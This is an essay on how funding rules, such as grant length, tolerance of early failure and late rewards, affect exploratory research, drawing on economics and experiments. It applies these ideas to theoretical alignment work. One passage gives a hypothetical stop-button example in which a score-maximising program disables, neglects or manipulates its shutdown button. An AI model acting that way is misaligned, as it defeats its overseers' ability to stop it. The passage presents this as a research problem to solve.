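# Funding people rather than projects for exploratory research

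## Funding a person, funding a project, and the work to be funded

A funding instrument is a set of rules covering who gets research money, for how long, with what freedom, and what the funder checks. The most familiar is the project grant. A scientist describes a piece of work with stated aims, other scientists review the description, and the funder pays for that work. The main example is the R01 of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which took up about half of the agency's grant spending in the early 2010s. Under an investigator award, the funder instead chooses a scientist, commits money for several years and lets that scientist decide what to study.

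Critics of project grants have a slogan, "fund people, not projects". They usually have exploration in mind, which is research that tries an untested approach, rather than exploitation, which continues with an approach already known to work. Philanthropists face the same choice when they fund theoretical work on AI alignment, a small field whose researchers need little besides time.

### Gene targeting at the NIH

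In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH for money to test whether he could alter one chosen gene in a living mammalian cell. He had been injecting DNA into cell nuclei through extremely fine glass needles, and had noticed that when many copies of a DNA segment entered a nucleus, the cell joined them head to tail in a single chain. His laboratory showed that the cell did this by homologous recombination, in which two matching stretches of DNA break and rejoin without disturbing the sequence at the join. Capecchi reasoned that the same machinery might replace a gene in the chromosome with an altered copy. Capecchi recalls in *Gene Targeting* that the reviewers thought it very unlikely that the injected DNA would ever find its match in the genome, and so saw no point in the experiments.

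Capecchi went ahead anyway. By 1984 he was confident that gene targeting worked in cultured cells, and when he applied again, the new critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". In 1987 he and a colleague reported disrupting a chosen gene in mouse embryonic stem cells, which can give rise to every tissue of the animal. Other laboratories used the method to breed "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. Capecchi shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies.

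The details weaken Capecchi's story as an argument for funding people. By his account the NIH turned down only "this part of the grant", and according to the DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41* he paid for gene targeting by diverting money from his other projects, much of which presumably came from the NIH. In *Statement from Jeremy M. Berg*, Berg (2007), then director of the NIH's institute for general medical sciences, called Capecchi and Smithies long-time grantees and put the institute's support for the two at nearly $20 million since 1968.

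The reviewers were right that targeted insertion would be rare. In Smith's interview *Mario R. Capecchi* (2007), Capecchi said that he expected this too, and was betting on a test sensitive enough to catch it. His laboratory later found about one targeted insertion for every thousand random ones. Smithies independently developed a gene-targeting method, so it is hard to say how much biology would have lost if Capecchi had obeyed them. Stories like his are also told more often than those of scientists who diverted grant money into ideas that failed.

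The case is still useful because it separates three things the slogan combines: how a grant is awarded, how freely it can be spent, and how the results are judged. The reviewers judged the experiments on the proposal and rejected them, but the grant left Capecchi enough freedom to move money to them. Four years later, the next reviewers rewarded what he had done, though he could have lost his funding if the experiments had failed.

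### What the slogan bundles together

Six features matter here, and a funder can set each of them more or less separately.

The slogan "people rather than projects" describes what a funder selects. Reviewers of an R01 judge a proposal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research, judges a scientist on research achievements and prospects for future contributions, according to Caltech's notice of the 2024 competition. The MacArthur Foundation goes further, accepting no applications for its fellowships and relying on nominations. It describes the award, in a passage quoted in *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients*, as "an investment in a person's originality, insight, and potential".

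How long funding lasts is a separate choice from whether it goes to a person or a project. A funder could pick people and pay them for six months, or pick projects and pay for a decade. An R01 runs for three to five years, while HHMI now appoints its investigators for seven-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. Complaints about short grants predate both schemes. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) recounts how the Depression pushed the Rockefeller Foundation from supporting institutions towards project grants of about three years. Alan Gregg, one of the foundation's senior officers, objected in a 1937 memorandum that the uncertainty of short-term grants "makes a mockery of long-term planning".

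The labels mislead most about how free a researcher is to change direction. Azoulay and Li define a grant as an upfront payment for research output that nobody can fully specify in advance. The funder does not tell the researcher exactly what to deliver, and cannot ask for the money back if the work fails. When US health officials built the modern NIH grant system in 1946, they included an explicit commitment to protect investigators' freedom while they worked. So an R01 is much looser than a contract, as Capecchi found, and an investigator award is looser still. At a UC Davis workshop concerned mainly with a sister HHMI scheme, panellists told applicants that the institute, unlike the NIH, does not expect them to complete every aim they propose. Milestone funding is among the most restrictive forms of project funding, because the funder releases the money in stages, each depending on a result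 agreed in advance.

The criteria for renewing funding deserve more attention than they get. Most American life-science laboratories depend on continual renewals of NIH grants, and Azoulay and Li point out that this gives scientists a strong reason to show productivity before the next review. A scientist with complete freedom this year may still avoid a risky idea because of what a panel will want to see in the fourth year. They say HHMI's first renewal review has been rather lax and has looked mostly at whether the investigator used the freedom to branch out. This is a form of tolerance for early failure, meaning a funder's commitment not to cut support because the first results are poor. HHMI's scientific leadership still decides on renewal after a panel's assessment, according to *Investigator Program*, a UT Dallas guide for applicants.

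The same no-strings award can give a researcher nearly total freedom in one field and rather little in another, because some research costs much more. A MacArthur fellowship is a large sum for a person but a modest one for a laboratory. It would support a mathematician comfortably for years, but a geneticist with a mouse colony and several staff would spend it quickly and would also need project grants, with all their conditions. HHMI, by contrast, employs its investigators, paying their salary, benefits and a research budget, and it also takes requests for major equipment.

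The last point is feedback, which people who argue about the slogan often forget. Capecchi received a written critique both times, though the first gave bad advice. HHMI investigators meet one another at scientific meetings every year. In a milestone programme, staff may help choose collaborators and set intermediate targets, and may stop the project early. An independent researcher, who works on grants without a post at a university, laboratory or company, has no department to turn to for comments. If the funder doesn't comment on the work, it may be nobody's job to do so.

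The table compares five instruments on these features. Small grants and milestone programmes vary a lot between funders, so their columns describe the usual case.

| Feature | R01 project grant | Howard Hughes investigator award | MacArthur fellowship | Short grant to an independent researcher | Milestone programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of selection | A proposal, with the applicant's record as a further criterion | A scientist, on past work and future prospects | A person, through nomination | A person with a short plan | A team's approach to a goal that the funder chose |
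| Length | Three to five years | Seven years | Five years | Usually a few months to a year | Stages within a programme of several years |
| Freedom to change direction | Moderate, and often wider in practice than on paper | Wide | Complete | Usually wide, for as long as the money lasts | Narrow; staff may alter the plan |
| Basis of renewal | Output so far and a new proposal, before peer reviewers | Panel assessment, then a decision by the institute's leadership | No renewal | A fresh application, often resting on visible output | The result agreed for each stage |
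| Amount | About $1.7 million on average in the early 2010s | Salary, benefits, research budget, equipment on request | $800,000 in the 2025 class | Roughly one person's living costs | Enough for a team; varies widely |
| Feedback | Written critiques at application and renewal | Annual meetings with other investigators; panel review | None required | Often little | Frequent, from programme staff |

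The R01 and the Howard Hughes award differ in every row of the table, so anyone who compares the two groups of scientists, as Azoulay and two colleagues have done, is comparing sets of rules and cannot easily tell which rule produced a difference. A funder that copies one feature of the Hughes award, such as choosing people instead of proposals, cannot count on getting the others.

### Most schemes are mixtures

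Even in the first row, reviewers judge the person as well as the project. In the mid-2010s the NIH gave its reviewers five main criteria, and two of them, "investigators" and "environment", concerned the applicant and their institution instead of the science. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues report in *Alternative Models of Research Funding* that the Australian Research Council's reviewers give 70% of the weight to the proposal and 30% to the researchers. The European Research Council used to weigh the two equally, but since 2023 it has asked its panels to give substantially more weight to the proposal.

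HHMI's investigator awards fund people, but the selection also considers their plans. The 2013 competition asked each applicant for a summary of major achievements of no more than 250 words and a summary of ongoing and planned research of up to 3,000 words, along with a curriculum vitae and a full bibliography. Unlike the plan in an R01 application, this plan serves as evidence about the scientist, who is then free to drop it.

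Fairly pure cases of funding people do exist. Directors at Germany's Max Planck Institutes receive an unconditional annual lump sum, and the Max Planck Society builds the research around the director instead of hiring for a field. Names can also be misleading. The US Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, could by law award only contracts, but Azoulay and Li note that these worked much like grants, with little emphasis on deliverables. It is safer to look at a scheme on each of the six features than to ask whether it funds people.

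### What alignment theorists do

Theoretical alignment research is conceptual and mathematical work, done mostly without large experiments, on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other alignment researchers train models and measure how they behave. Theorists try to state precisely what could go wrong with a capable system, then look for a design that rules it out or a proof that no design of a certain kind can.

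One of their questions concerns a stop button. Suppose a program runs a factory and always takes the action with the highest expected score. It earns 100 points if it runs the factory until the end of the year and 0 if somebody presses the button first, and the chance of a press is 10%. If the program leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. If it can disconnect the button for a 1-point penalty, it will, because it then scores 99.

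Awarding 100 points for a stop as well keeps the program from disconnecting the button, because leaving it alone now yields 100 whether or not anyone presses it, while disconnecting it yields 99. But if the wiring needs upkeep that takes 1 point off the score, the program lets the wiring rot, because a working button adds nothing to the score. If the award for a stop is raised to 120, the program does best by provoking someone into pressing the button on the first morning. The research question is whether any rule for choosing actions gives a system that does useful work, neither blocks the button nor tries to get it pressed, keeps it working, and passes the same behaviour on to any programs it writes.

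This problem is hard to write up as a project with deliverables. The first three months could go to a survey of existing proposals and the next three to a catalogue of how each one fails. After that, the only task left to schedule is "find the right rule", which is the whole problem. The work might instead prove that no such rule exists, or show that the question needs different terms. Either result would be useful, but neither would match the aims in the application. Much of the work also comes before any proof, in finding a formal statement that captures the original worry. Seeing why the 100-point award fails is progress, but it would look like a setback in a quarterly report.

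Azoulay and Li argue that grants suit this kind of work, where nobody can specify the solution in advance. Their example from theory is a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, titled "concrete computational complexity", to Ronald Rivest, then a young assistant professor at MIT. Rivest used it to develop the RSA cryptosystem with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, and RSA became a foundation of secure commerce on the internet. The NSF had not anticipated this result. The example also shows that a grant with a broad enough title can leave a theorist plenty of room.

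Capecchi's proposal was in one respect easier to judge than a proposal about the stop button, because he could say exactly what success would be. It would be a cell with the altered gene in the right place, and reviewers could form a view of how likely that was. A theorist often cannot define success so precisely, so reviewers have less to estimate and no definite result to set as a milestone. But a theorist costs far less than a genetics laboratory. The costs are a salary, some travel, and the time of a few colleagues who can spot that the button's wiring will rot.

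## The economic theory of motivating exploration

Capecchi put almost all his effort into an idea that his reviewers had rejected, although he expected failure to end his NIH funding. A funder cannot count on finding many people like that. Economists have asked which rules would lead an ordinary, fairly cautious researcher to try something that will probably fail. The usual starting point is a model by the finance economist Gustavo Manso in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). He had mainly companies and their managers in mind, but the model applies to grants quite easily.

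### A known method and an untested one

Manso builds on the bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines learns about each one only by playing it. The researcher in Manso's model works for two periods and in each chooses between a conventional method with a known chance of success and a new method whose chance of success is unknown. At first the new method seems less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but a single success would make it seem the more likely of the two.

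Suppose a researcher can use a known method that succeeds half the time or try a new one that has a one-in-three chance of being sound. The new method succeeds with probability 0.9 if it is sound and never if it is unsound, so a first attempt succeeds with probability 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3. A success proves that the method is sound, so she keeps using it. A failure cuts the chance that it is sound to one in twenty-one, so she goes back to the known method.

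Exploring in this way yields 0.3 successes on average in the first period. Each later period yields 0.9 if the first attempt worked and 0.5 if it did not, which averages 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Over two periods, exploring yields 0.92 expected successes, compared with 1.0 for the known method, so it isn't worthwhile. Over five periods, it yields 0.3 + 4 × 0.62 = 2.78, compared with 2.5. Exploring yields 0.2 fewer successes than the known method in the first period and 0.12 more in each later period, so it is worthwhile only over three or more periods.

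If the funder instead ends support after a failure in the first period, whichever method the researcher used, exploring now yields 0.3 + 0.3 × 4 × 0.9 = 1.38 over five periods, while the known method yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.5. The researcher therefore chooses the known method. The rule treats both methods alike, but it discourages exploration because the new method fails at the first attempt 70% of the time and the known one only 50%. Under this rule, exploring has the higher expected yield only if the researcher has at least twelve periods ahead of her, compared with three without it.

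Exploration is also more valuable when other people can use the result. Suppose two researchers have two periods each. If one tries the new method first and both then use whichever method looks better, they expect 2.04 successes between them, compared with 2.0 if both use the known method throughout. Manso makes the same point about teams. A funder of published science therefore has reason to want more exploration than a researcher would choose if she counted only her own successes.

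### Paying for a gamble the funder cannot see

So far the researcher has cared only about successes. Manso assumes that the researcher also finds work burdensome and might idle, and adds a funder who sees the results but not which method produced them. The funder promises payments that depend on the sequence of results and are never negative. Manso then looks for the cheapest set of payments that makes exploring the researcher's best choice.

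Scientists on grants are seldom paid for each success, but the need to renew their grants gives them a similar incentive. In *NIH Peer Review*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012) call the incentives of the NIH system "extremely high-powered", because many life scientists hold posts in departments that have few obligations to them once their grants run out.

The table below applies Manso's two-period formulas to the example's numbers. It assumes that an idle researcher succeeds a quarter of the time, as in Manso's illustration, and that the new method takes twice as much effort as the known one. Payments are measured in units of the researcher's effort cost for one period's work with the known method.

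| First period | Second period | Cheapest contract for using the known method | Cheapest contract for trying the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 8 | 17.5 |
| Failure | Success | 4 | 6.75 |
| Failure | Failure | 0 | 2.75 |
| Success | Failure | 4 | 0 |

The contract for the known method is ordinary performance pay, 4 for each success regardless of order. The contract for the new method pays a researcher who fails twice more than one who succeeds and then fails, because the funder cannot see which method the researcher used and has to infer it from the results. A payment for early success would mostly go to people using the known method. Early failure is 1.4 times as likely with the new method as with the known one (0.7 against 0.5), while two successes are only 1.08 times as likely (0.27 against 0.25). Paying for early failure is therefore the cheaper way to favour exploration.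 Paying only for early failure would also reward idleness, so the contract needs the large payment for two successes as well.

Manso finds that funders should pay for failure only in some cases. In this example, they should do so only if the new method takes at least about one and a half times the effort of the known one. Below that, the funder pays nothing for the first result, good or bad, and rewards success in the second period. The model allows only two outcomes, and Manso concedes that with more of them the best contract might reward a spectacular early success. In all the two-outcome cases, early failure doesn't reduce the researcher's pay, and the reward for success comes late.

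These payments work only if the researcher believes before she starts that she will receive them. A funder who decides payments separately each period can reward only the latest result. If the funder rewards success in the first period, she uses the known method, and if it rewards failure, she idles, because idling fails more often than the new method (75% against 70%) and takes no effort. Manso proves that when the new method takes enough effort, no series of short contracts will produce exploration. In the example, short contracts work only if the new method takes less than about 30% of the effort of the known one.

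The funder is also tempted to break this promise. After an early failure, the researcher is using a conventional method, and a new applicant may look like a better use of the money. Manso finds that a funder may need to commit to keeping a researcher even when dismissing them would by then save money. In *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), he gives tenure as an example of such protection. A funder can also make this commitment through an explicit long contract or a reputation for keeping its word.

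Dismissal can still be useful, because the threat of it discourages idling as well as exploration. Which effect matters more depends on whether the researcher is more tempted to idle or to write safe papers. A funder worried about idling has a reason to keep grants short, but short grants make safe papers more likely.

Manso also considers a funder who can judge the first result better than the researcher can. If the funder doesn't share that judgement, the researcher cannot know whether to continue with the new method or drop it. Her best plan over five periods is then to use the known method throughout, which yields 2.5 successes on average, because trying the new method once and then reverting regardless yields only 2.3. Exploring is better only if she hears how the first attempt went. This feedback carries no penalty, and it matters most where people cannot easily see their own failures.

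*Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) found support for the model in a laboratory experiment, and *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) found a similar pattern among HHMI investigators.

An appendix to the HHMI study extends the model to freedom of search. Azoulay and colleagues compare a researcher who must stay with one project for both periods with one who may switch. Both have secure funding and care about how much they like a project as well as its results. The researcher who cannot switch picks the untested project only if she likes it more, because its average chance of success is lower and she cannot act on what she learns. The one who can switch may pick it, since a failure takes up only one period. In the five-period example, a researcher who must keep using the new method averages 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 successes, compared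 with 2.78 if she can drop it.

Their comparison overstates the difference between funders, since Capecchi could change direction on an R01. But the grant gave him no assurance about what would happen if he failed, so the difference lies more in the funder's commitment than in the researcher's freedom.

### Work that is hard to measure

The funder in Manso's model can tell success from failure. Bengt Holmström asked what to do when results are a poor guide to what a person did. In *Agency Costs and Innovation* (1988), he argues that innovative projects are usually like this. They often fail, run into contingencies that nobody could foresee, take years, and depend heavily on human effort, and there is little to compare them with.

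In his simplest model, the result equals effort plus luck, and the funder pays a fixed salary plus a share of the result. A larger share motivates more effort but makes the researcher's pay depend more on luck, and a cautious person wants compensation for that. The best share is 1/(1 + rkσ²), where r measures dislike of risk, k how quickly the burden of extra effort grows, and σ² the variance of luck. With r and k both equal to 1, the best share is one half when the variance is 1 and one tenth when it is 9, so the best contract is close to a fixed salary when luck dominates.

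Another reason for weak incentives is that strong ones can draw attention away from work that is hard to measure. Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), point out that a factory paying by volume may get more output of worse quality if quality is hard to measure. According to MIT Sloan's account of a lecture, Holmström made the same point about teachers, who may neglect creativity if their salaries depend on test scores. Similarly, a science funder that rewards the number of papers should expect researchers to focus on publishing more, possibly at the expense of exploratory work that is harder to measure.

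Holmström says that weaker rewards for output call for closer direct monitoring to compensate, and that a funder may do best to restrict what else the person can work on. His argument therefore does not support unconditional funding. He also argues that exploratory and routine work mix badly. If one person does both, strong rewards for the routine work draw attention away from the exploratory work, and weak rewards for both lead the person to neglect the routine work. It is cheaper to give the two kinds of work to different people. An award that releases a researcher from duties with easily counted output may therefore help in a way that the same sum, added to an ordinary academic job, would not.

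Both economists reject pay for early results, but Manso keeps a large reward for late success, whereas Holmström would weaken rewards throughout. If a funder can eventually recognise success, as everybody could with gene targeting, it can use Manso's late reward. The case for a salary is stronger where experts may still disagree after ten years about whether an idea was good. Danil Dmitriev, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Motivating Creativity* (2022), considers a funder who wants people to keep switching to new ideas when each switch is costly. He finds that the best scheme pays for success in highly variable amounts, and that it works fully only if the person has a good enough alternative to fall back on.

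### The case for stopping early

Venture capitalists do much of what Manso warns against. They fund a start-up in stages and abandon it when a stage goes badly. The economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf defend this practice in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*. They argue that at the earliest stage nobody can tell what a new technology is worth without a sequence of investments, and that most ventures fail completely while a few succeed hugely.

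Suppose a project needs 1 unit of money for a first stage and 9 for a second. The first stage succeeds one time in five. After a success the project is worth 40, and after a failure nothing, so its average value is 8. A funder who has promised to pay for both stages would spend 10 and should refuse. A funder who can stop after a failure would spend 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 on average and should accept. With a budget of 100, a funder who always pays for both stages could back ten such projects and expect two successes, while one who stops after failures could back about thirty-five and expect seven.

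In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf warn that investors who try to encourage innovation by tolerating failure may end up funding less radical projects. Founders like patient investors, but patience costs money, so patient investors demand a larger share of the company. The projects least able to give up that share are those whose first stage reveals the most, because the right to stop them is worth the most. If founders fear early failure enough, every investor may choose patience to attract them, leaving nobody to fund the most experimental ideas. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest this as a reason for the scarcity of radical start-ups in Europe and Japan, but their evidence is anecdotal. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) add that as experiments get cheaper, the right to abandon them becomes more valuable, which worsens the conflict between tolerating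 failure and funding radical projects.

A charity takes no share in the research it pays for, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf accept that universities and governments can be patient with radical work because they need no financial return. But a charity's budget is finite, so it could also start thirty-five projects instead of ten by keeping the right to stop them after the first stage. That gain depends on the first stage being cheap and informative and the second being expensive. A theorist's second year costs about as much as the first. If both stages in the example cost 5, the right to stop saves an average of 4 per project instead of 7.2, and one poor year may be weak evidence about a theorist's idea anyway.

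The two theories also differ in what the funder is patient with. In the *Guillotine* model, the patient investor keeps funding a project that has failed. In Manso's model, the researcher drops the failed method and the funder keeps paying the researcher. An award to a person can therefore keep much of the benefit of stopping early, because the researcher does the stopping. Suppose that after her first failure the researcher in the five-period example has another untested idea with the same odds. Trying it raises her expected total from 2.78 to 2.89, without the funder having to replace anyone.

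This depends on researchers being willing to give up on their own ideas. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf remark that entrepreneurs seem to want to continue whatever the prospects, and scientists who have staked their reputation on a theory presumably do too. It also depends on the project having failed because of the idea. If the failure shows that the researcher has poor judgement, a funder would do better to give the money to someone else.

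### Choosing the people

Manso's model assumes that the funder knows the odds of success and that these depend only on the method, so any researcher who tried the new method would do equally well. A funder choosing whom to support for seven years cannot assume this, and in the worked example the differences between researchers matter a great deal. If one in two of a researcher's untested ideas is sound, instead of one in three, exploring for five periods yields 3.17 successes instead of 2.78. That gain of 0.39 is larger than the 0.28 that the funder gets by persuading the original researcher to explore. If only one idea in five is sound, exploring yields 2.47 successes, slightly fewer than playing safe, so tolerating failure does not help.

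People also differ in their motives. The researcher in Manso's model works for payment and dislikes effort. In the limiting case where she doesn't mind the effort of either method, her interests don't conflict with the funder's and she needs no special contract. A mathematician who would work on the stop button for its own sake may be close to that case. If so, the funder's main task is to find her and avoid giving her reasons to do something safer.

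How readily a funder can end support also affects whom it is willing to choose. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare two economics PhD programmes. Chicago is known for cutting many students after the general exams, and MIT graduates most of those it admits. They predict that Chicago will take more unconventional applicants, because it can find out later whether they are good, while MIT will prefer conventionally strong ones. By the same reasoning, a venture fund that promises never to remove a founder should favour founders with a record of success, and a seven-year award with a lenient first review should push its funder towards people who have already proved themselves.

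A funder might hope that the contract itself would attract creative people and deter conventional and idle ones. Manso raises this possibility in his conclusion and leaves it for future research.

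## Experiments on contracts and grant length

Manso's model predicts that people explore more when they are not penalized for early failure and are rewarded for late success. Comparing scientists on different grants is a poor test of this, because one group may do better simply because the funders chose different people, which is called a selection effect. Assigning contracts at random avoids this problem. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is then a treatment effect, caused by the contract itself.

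### A lemonade stand under five contracts

Ederer and Manso had each subject run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, in a session of about an hour at a Harvard Business School computer laboratory. In every period the subject chose a location, a price, a colour, and the amounts of sugar and lemon, then saw the profit and one piece of customer feedback, such as a complaint that the lemonade was too sweet.

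A letter from the previous manager recommended selling sour, expensive green lemonade in the business district. The advice was sound, but the manager admitted never having tried another location. The most profitable strategy was to sell sweet, cheap pink lemonade by the school. Subjects who moved there with the old recipe lost money, and they had to change at least two other things substantially just to match the old profit.

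Some subjects received a fixed wage of 50 francs a period, in a laboratory currency worth one cent per franc. Others received half of all their profits, and a third group received half of their profits from only the last ten periods. Two more groups had the same contract as the third, but their session would end after ten periods if they had made less than 800 francs by then. One of these two groups would receive a "golden parachute" of 250 francs if that happened.

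| Contract | Subjects | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Ended at the school | Best profit in one period, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 128 francs |
| Share of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 117 francs |
| Share of late profits | 47 | 82% | 80% | 145 francs |
| Share of late profits, with threat of termination | 71 | 47% | 45% | 126 francs |
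| Share of late profits, with threat and parachute | 78 | 59% | 65% | 134 francs |

For the two groups under threat, the last two columns leave out the subjects whose sessions ended early.

The best location was the school, and twice as many subjects found it when they were paid a share of only their late profits as when they were paid a share of all profits. Subjects paid only on late profits also had the highest average profit over the whole session, at 111 francs a period, compared with 102 for those on a fixed wage and 96 for those paid a share of all profits, but they took home the least money. Subjects paid a share of all profits mostly kept the manager's recipe and adjusted it. The more risk-averse among them, as measured by a separate test, explored less and ended at the school less often.

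The fixed wage is the closest of these contracts to a no-strings fellowship, and it came second. Its subjects could explore without losing pay, and many did, but less methodically. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 for the late-pay group, and 55% of them kept careful records, compared with 82%. Many said in a questionnaire that they had tried to put in as little effort as possible. Scientists who choose their own problems, and whose reputations depend on the work, have reasons to try hard that people earning $10 to run a simulated lemonade stand mostly lack, so the experiment may well understate how much unconditional money achieves in research.

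The threat of termination removed most of the benefit of basing pay on later profits. Subjects under threat explored about as little as those paid a share of profits throughout. A subject could reach the 800 francs needed to avoid termination with the manager's recipe alone, and Ederer and Manso stress that their prediction depended on this. A threshold that only explorers could reach might have had the opposite effect. The standard for renewing a grant probably resembles the threshold they used, since steady, safe work usually passes.

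The parachute paid about half of what a subject could expect to earn by avoiding termination, and it restored some of the exploration. The evidence that it helped is weaker than the evidence that the threat of termination did harm. When Ederer and Manso counted every subject's location at the end of the tenth period, including those whose sessions then ended, the threat still had a clear harmful effect, but the parachute's benefit could have been due to chance.

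Subjects on late pay might also have taken the contract as a hint that exploring was worthwhile. To check, the experimenters showed another 70 people both the full profit share and the late-pay contract, and each rolled a die to decide which one applied. Of those who rolled late pay, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of those who rolled the profit share. Most of the effect therefore came from the contract itself rather than from any hint it gave.

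In a second experiment, 30 students and others from the subject pool at the University of California, Los Angeles, played Manso's two-period model almost exactly, as a game about prospecting for gold. One mountain yielded gold half the time. Another was either rich and always yielded gold, or empty and never did. Participants could also stay at home, which cost nothing but yielded no gold. When the uncertain mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first if they received a tenth of the second period's gold, but only nine did if they received a tenth of the gold from both periods. On a fixed wage, three tried it first and 25 stayed at home. For a share of the gold from both periods to make exploring worthwhile, the employer would have had to give them 27%.

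Late pay lowered the employer's expected profit when the uncertain mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich. More than half the subjects stayed at home in the first period, and expected profit was 59 nuggets, compared with 76 under the ordinary share. Late pay is a good contract only if there is something worth exploring for. The experimenters had made sure of this in the lemonade game, and the letter included a hint about it.

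Laboratory tasks are also short. These subjects gave up a few minutes and a few dollars to explore, and they learned how they had done after every period. Someone working on the stop-button problem may need a year to find out that an approach has failed, and must consider their career in the meantime. The subjects did not choose their contracts either, so the experiment cannot show which people would apply for each type.

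Huang, Jiang and Li (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat of the lemonade experiment with at least 379 subjects in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. They planned to finish in April 2026 and had posted no results when they last updated the entry in March 2026.

### What professors would do with a longer grant

HHMI lengthened its appointments from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets scientists take more risk. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed American professors about this idea. They emailed about 132,000 people at roughly 150 of the country's largest research institutions, and about 3% completed the survey. The sample was 4,175 active researchers in fields from history to medicine, 59% of them tenured.

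Each professor in the survey imagined suddenly receiving a grant to spend on any research. The grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years, were random. The professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would make possible from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, projects less related to current work, larger ongoing projects, and greater accuracy.

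Across the whole sample, 53% chose riskier projects, and the length of the grant made no detectable difference. Myers and Tham then used machine-learning methods to look for groups that responded differently, and found a difference by tenure. They estimate that doubling the length of a grant raises the share of tenured professors who choose riskier projects by about three percentage points and lowers the share among untenured professors by nearly four. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors face a decision about their jobs too soon for a longer grant to help. Those on the tenure track were, on average, about two and a half years from that decision.

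This result needs some caution because it came from a search through dozens of characteristics, which can turn up patterns by chance. But two different methods picked out tenure, and the result fits the theory that security encourages risk. The survey randomised grants, not tenure, and tenured professors are also older and better known, and have more resources to fall back on, so job security may not be the whole explanation. Whether it is matters for theorists outside universities, who have nothing like tenure.

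Grant length most clearly affected speed. Doubling the length cut the share of professors who would use the money to work faster by about four percentage points, whether or not they had tenure. Larger grants led professors to expand ongoing projects, while smaller ones led them to try new directions, though the evidence on new directions is weaker after a correction for the number of tests. Drug companies, by contrast, have explored more after windfalls. Myers and Tham suggest that a new direction may need something scarce, such as the right postdoctoral researcher, so a laboratory can easily spend a little money on it but not a lot.

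The estimated effects of grant size and length are all small. In 2015 the NIH introduced an award that was about 30% longer and 15% smaller than the R01. By Myers and Tham's estimates, a change of that size would raise the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects from 59% to 60% and lower the share among other professors from 47% to 45%. Shifting any of the five choices by ten percentage points would require grants to differ by around $2 million, eight years, or both.

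The laboratory contracts changed behaviour by 40 points and the hypothetical grants by only one or two, because the laboratory changed what people earned money for. The survey changed only the size and length of a grant, leaving professors with the same salaries, tenure reviews and need to win the next grant. It also did not mention how the funder would treat failure, which is central to Manso's model. The survey is therefore good evidence that a few more years will not do much by themselves, but it barely tests the effect of tolerating early failure.

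The survey also records stated choices rather than behaviour, which could mislead in either direction. Professors give up nothing by ticking "riskier projects", so the 53% is probably too high. But a professor who would take slightly more risk with a three-year grant and far more with a ten-year one ticks the same box for both, so the survey may miss part of the effect of length.

The low response rate seems to be less of a problem. Myers and Tham randomised the reminders and rewards they used to recruit people, and the strongest combination raised the response rate from 1.9% to 4.5%. This let them check whether people who needed more persuasion answered differently, and they found little sign of it. Respondents' institutions received only slightly less research money than average, and the salaries they reported mostly matched public records. RePEc's publication list for Myers, *Kyle Roy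 Myers*, still listed the study only as a working paper in 2026.

### The price of an extra year

In another part of the survey, an anonymous donor offered each professor a choice between a shorter grant and a longer one. The survey gave the length of both grants but the amount of only the shorter one, and the professor named the amount that would make the longer one equally attractive. The shorter grants averaged $782,000 over three and a half years, and the professors were willing to accept an average of $607,000 over eight years instead.

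Myers and Tham summarise these answers with a formula for the value of a grant to a researcher:

value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

Here A is the amount, D is the length in years, and α is a number that differs between researchers and cancels out when one person compares two grants. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much money matters relative to time. The estimate of γ is 0.77, so doubling the money raises the value of a grant by about 70%, while doubling the time raises it by about 17%.

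According to the formula, a professor with the average shorter grant would also give up about $57,000 to have it for one more year. Without the tenth of respondents most willing to trade money for time, the estimate falls to $34,000, and Myers and Tham settle on about $50,000. The amount rises with the size of the grant. For a two-year grant of $100,000, a third year would be worth about $12,000.

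These prices are low partly because an extra year in the survey brought no extra money, only a later deadline for spending the same sum, and the professors already had salaries and often other grants. An extra year of a Hughes appointment brings another year's salary and research budget, so the low prices do not show that researchers care little about lasting support. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates that more guaranteed funding would lead researchers to spend less time raising money and about 25% more time on research overall.

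Professors who put more value on longer grants tended to be younger, to do cheaper research, to draw less of their salary from grants, to dislike risk more, and to be less successful at raising money. Myers and Tham combined these five traits into one score and divided the sample into fifths. An extra year was worth about $71,000 to the fifth with the strongest preference for time and $44,000 to the fifth with the weakest. Success at raising money made a large difference on its own, with an extra year worth $72,000 to the least successful third and $47,000 to the most successful. Tenure made little difference to the value of an extra year.

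Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant probably matter more for who applies than for what the winners do. This is plausible, but they measured preferences, not actual applications. If they are right, a funder that offers longer, smaller grants to encourage risky science may attract applicants who are more cautious than average.

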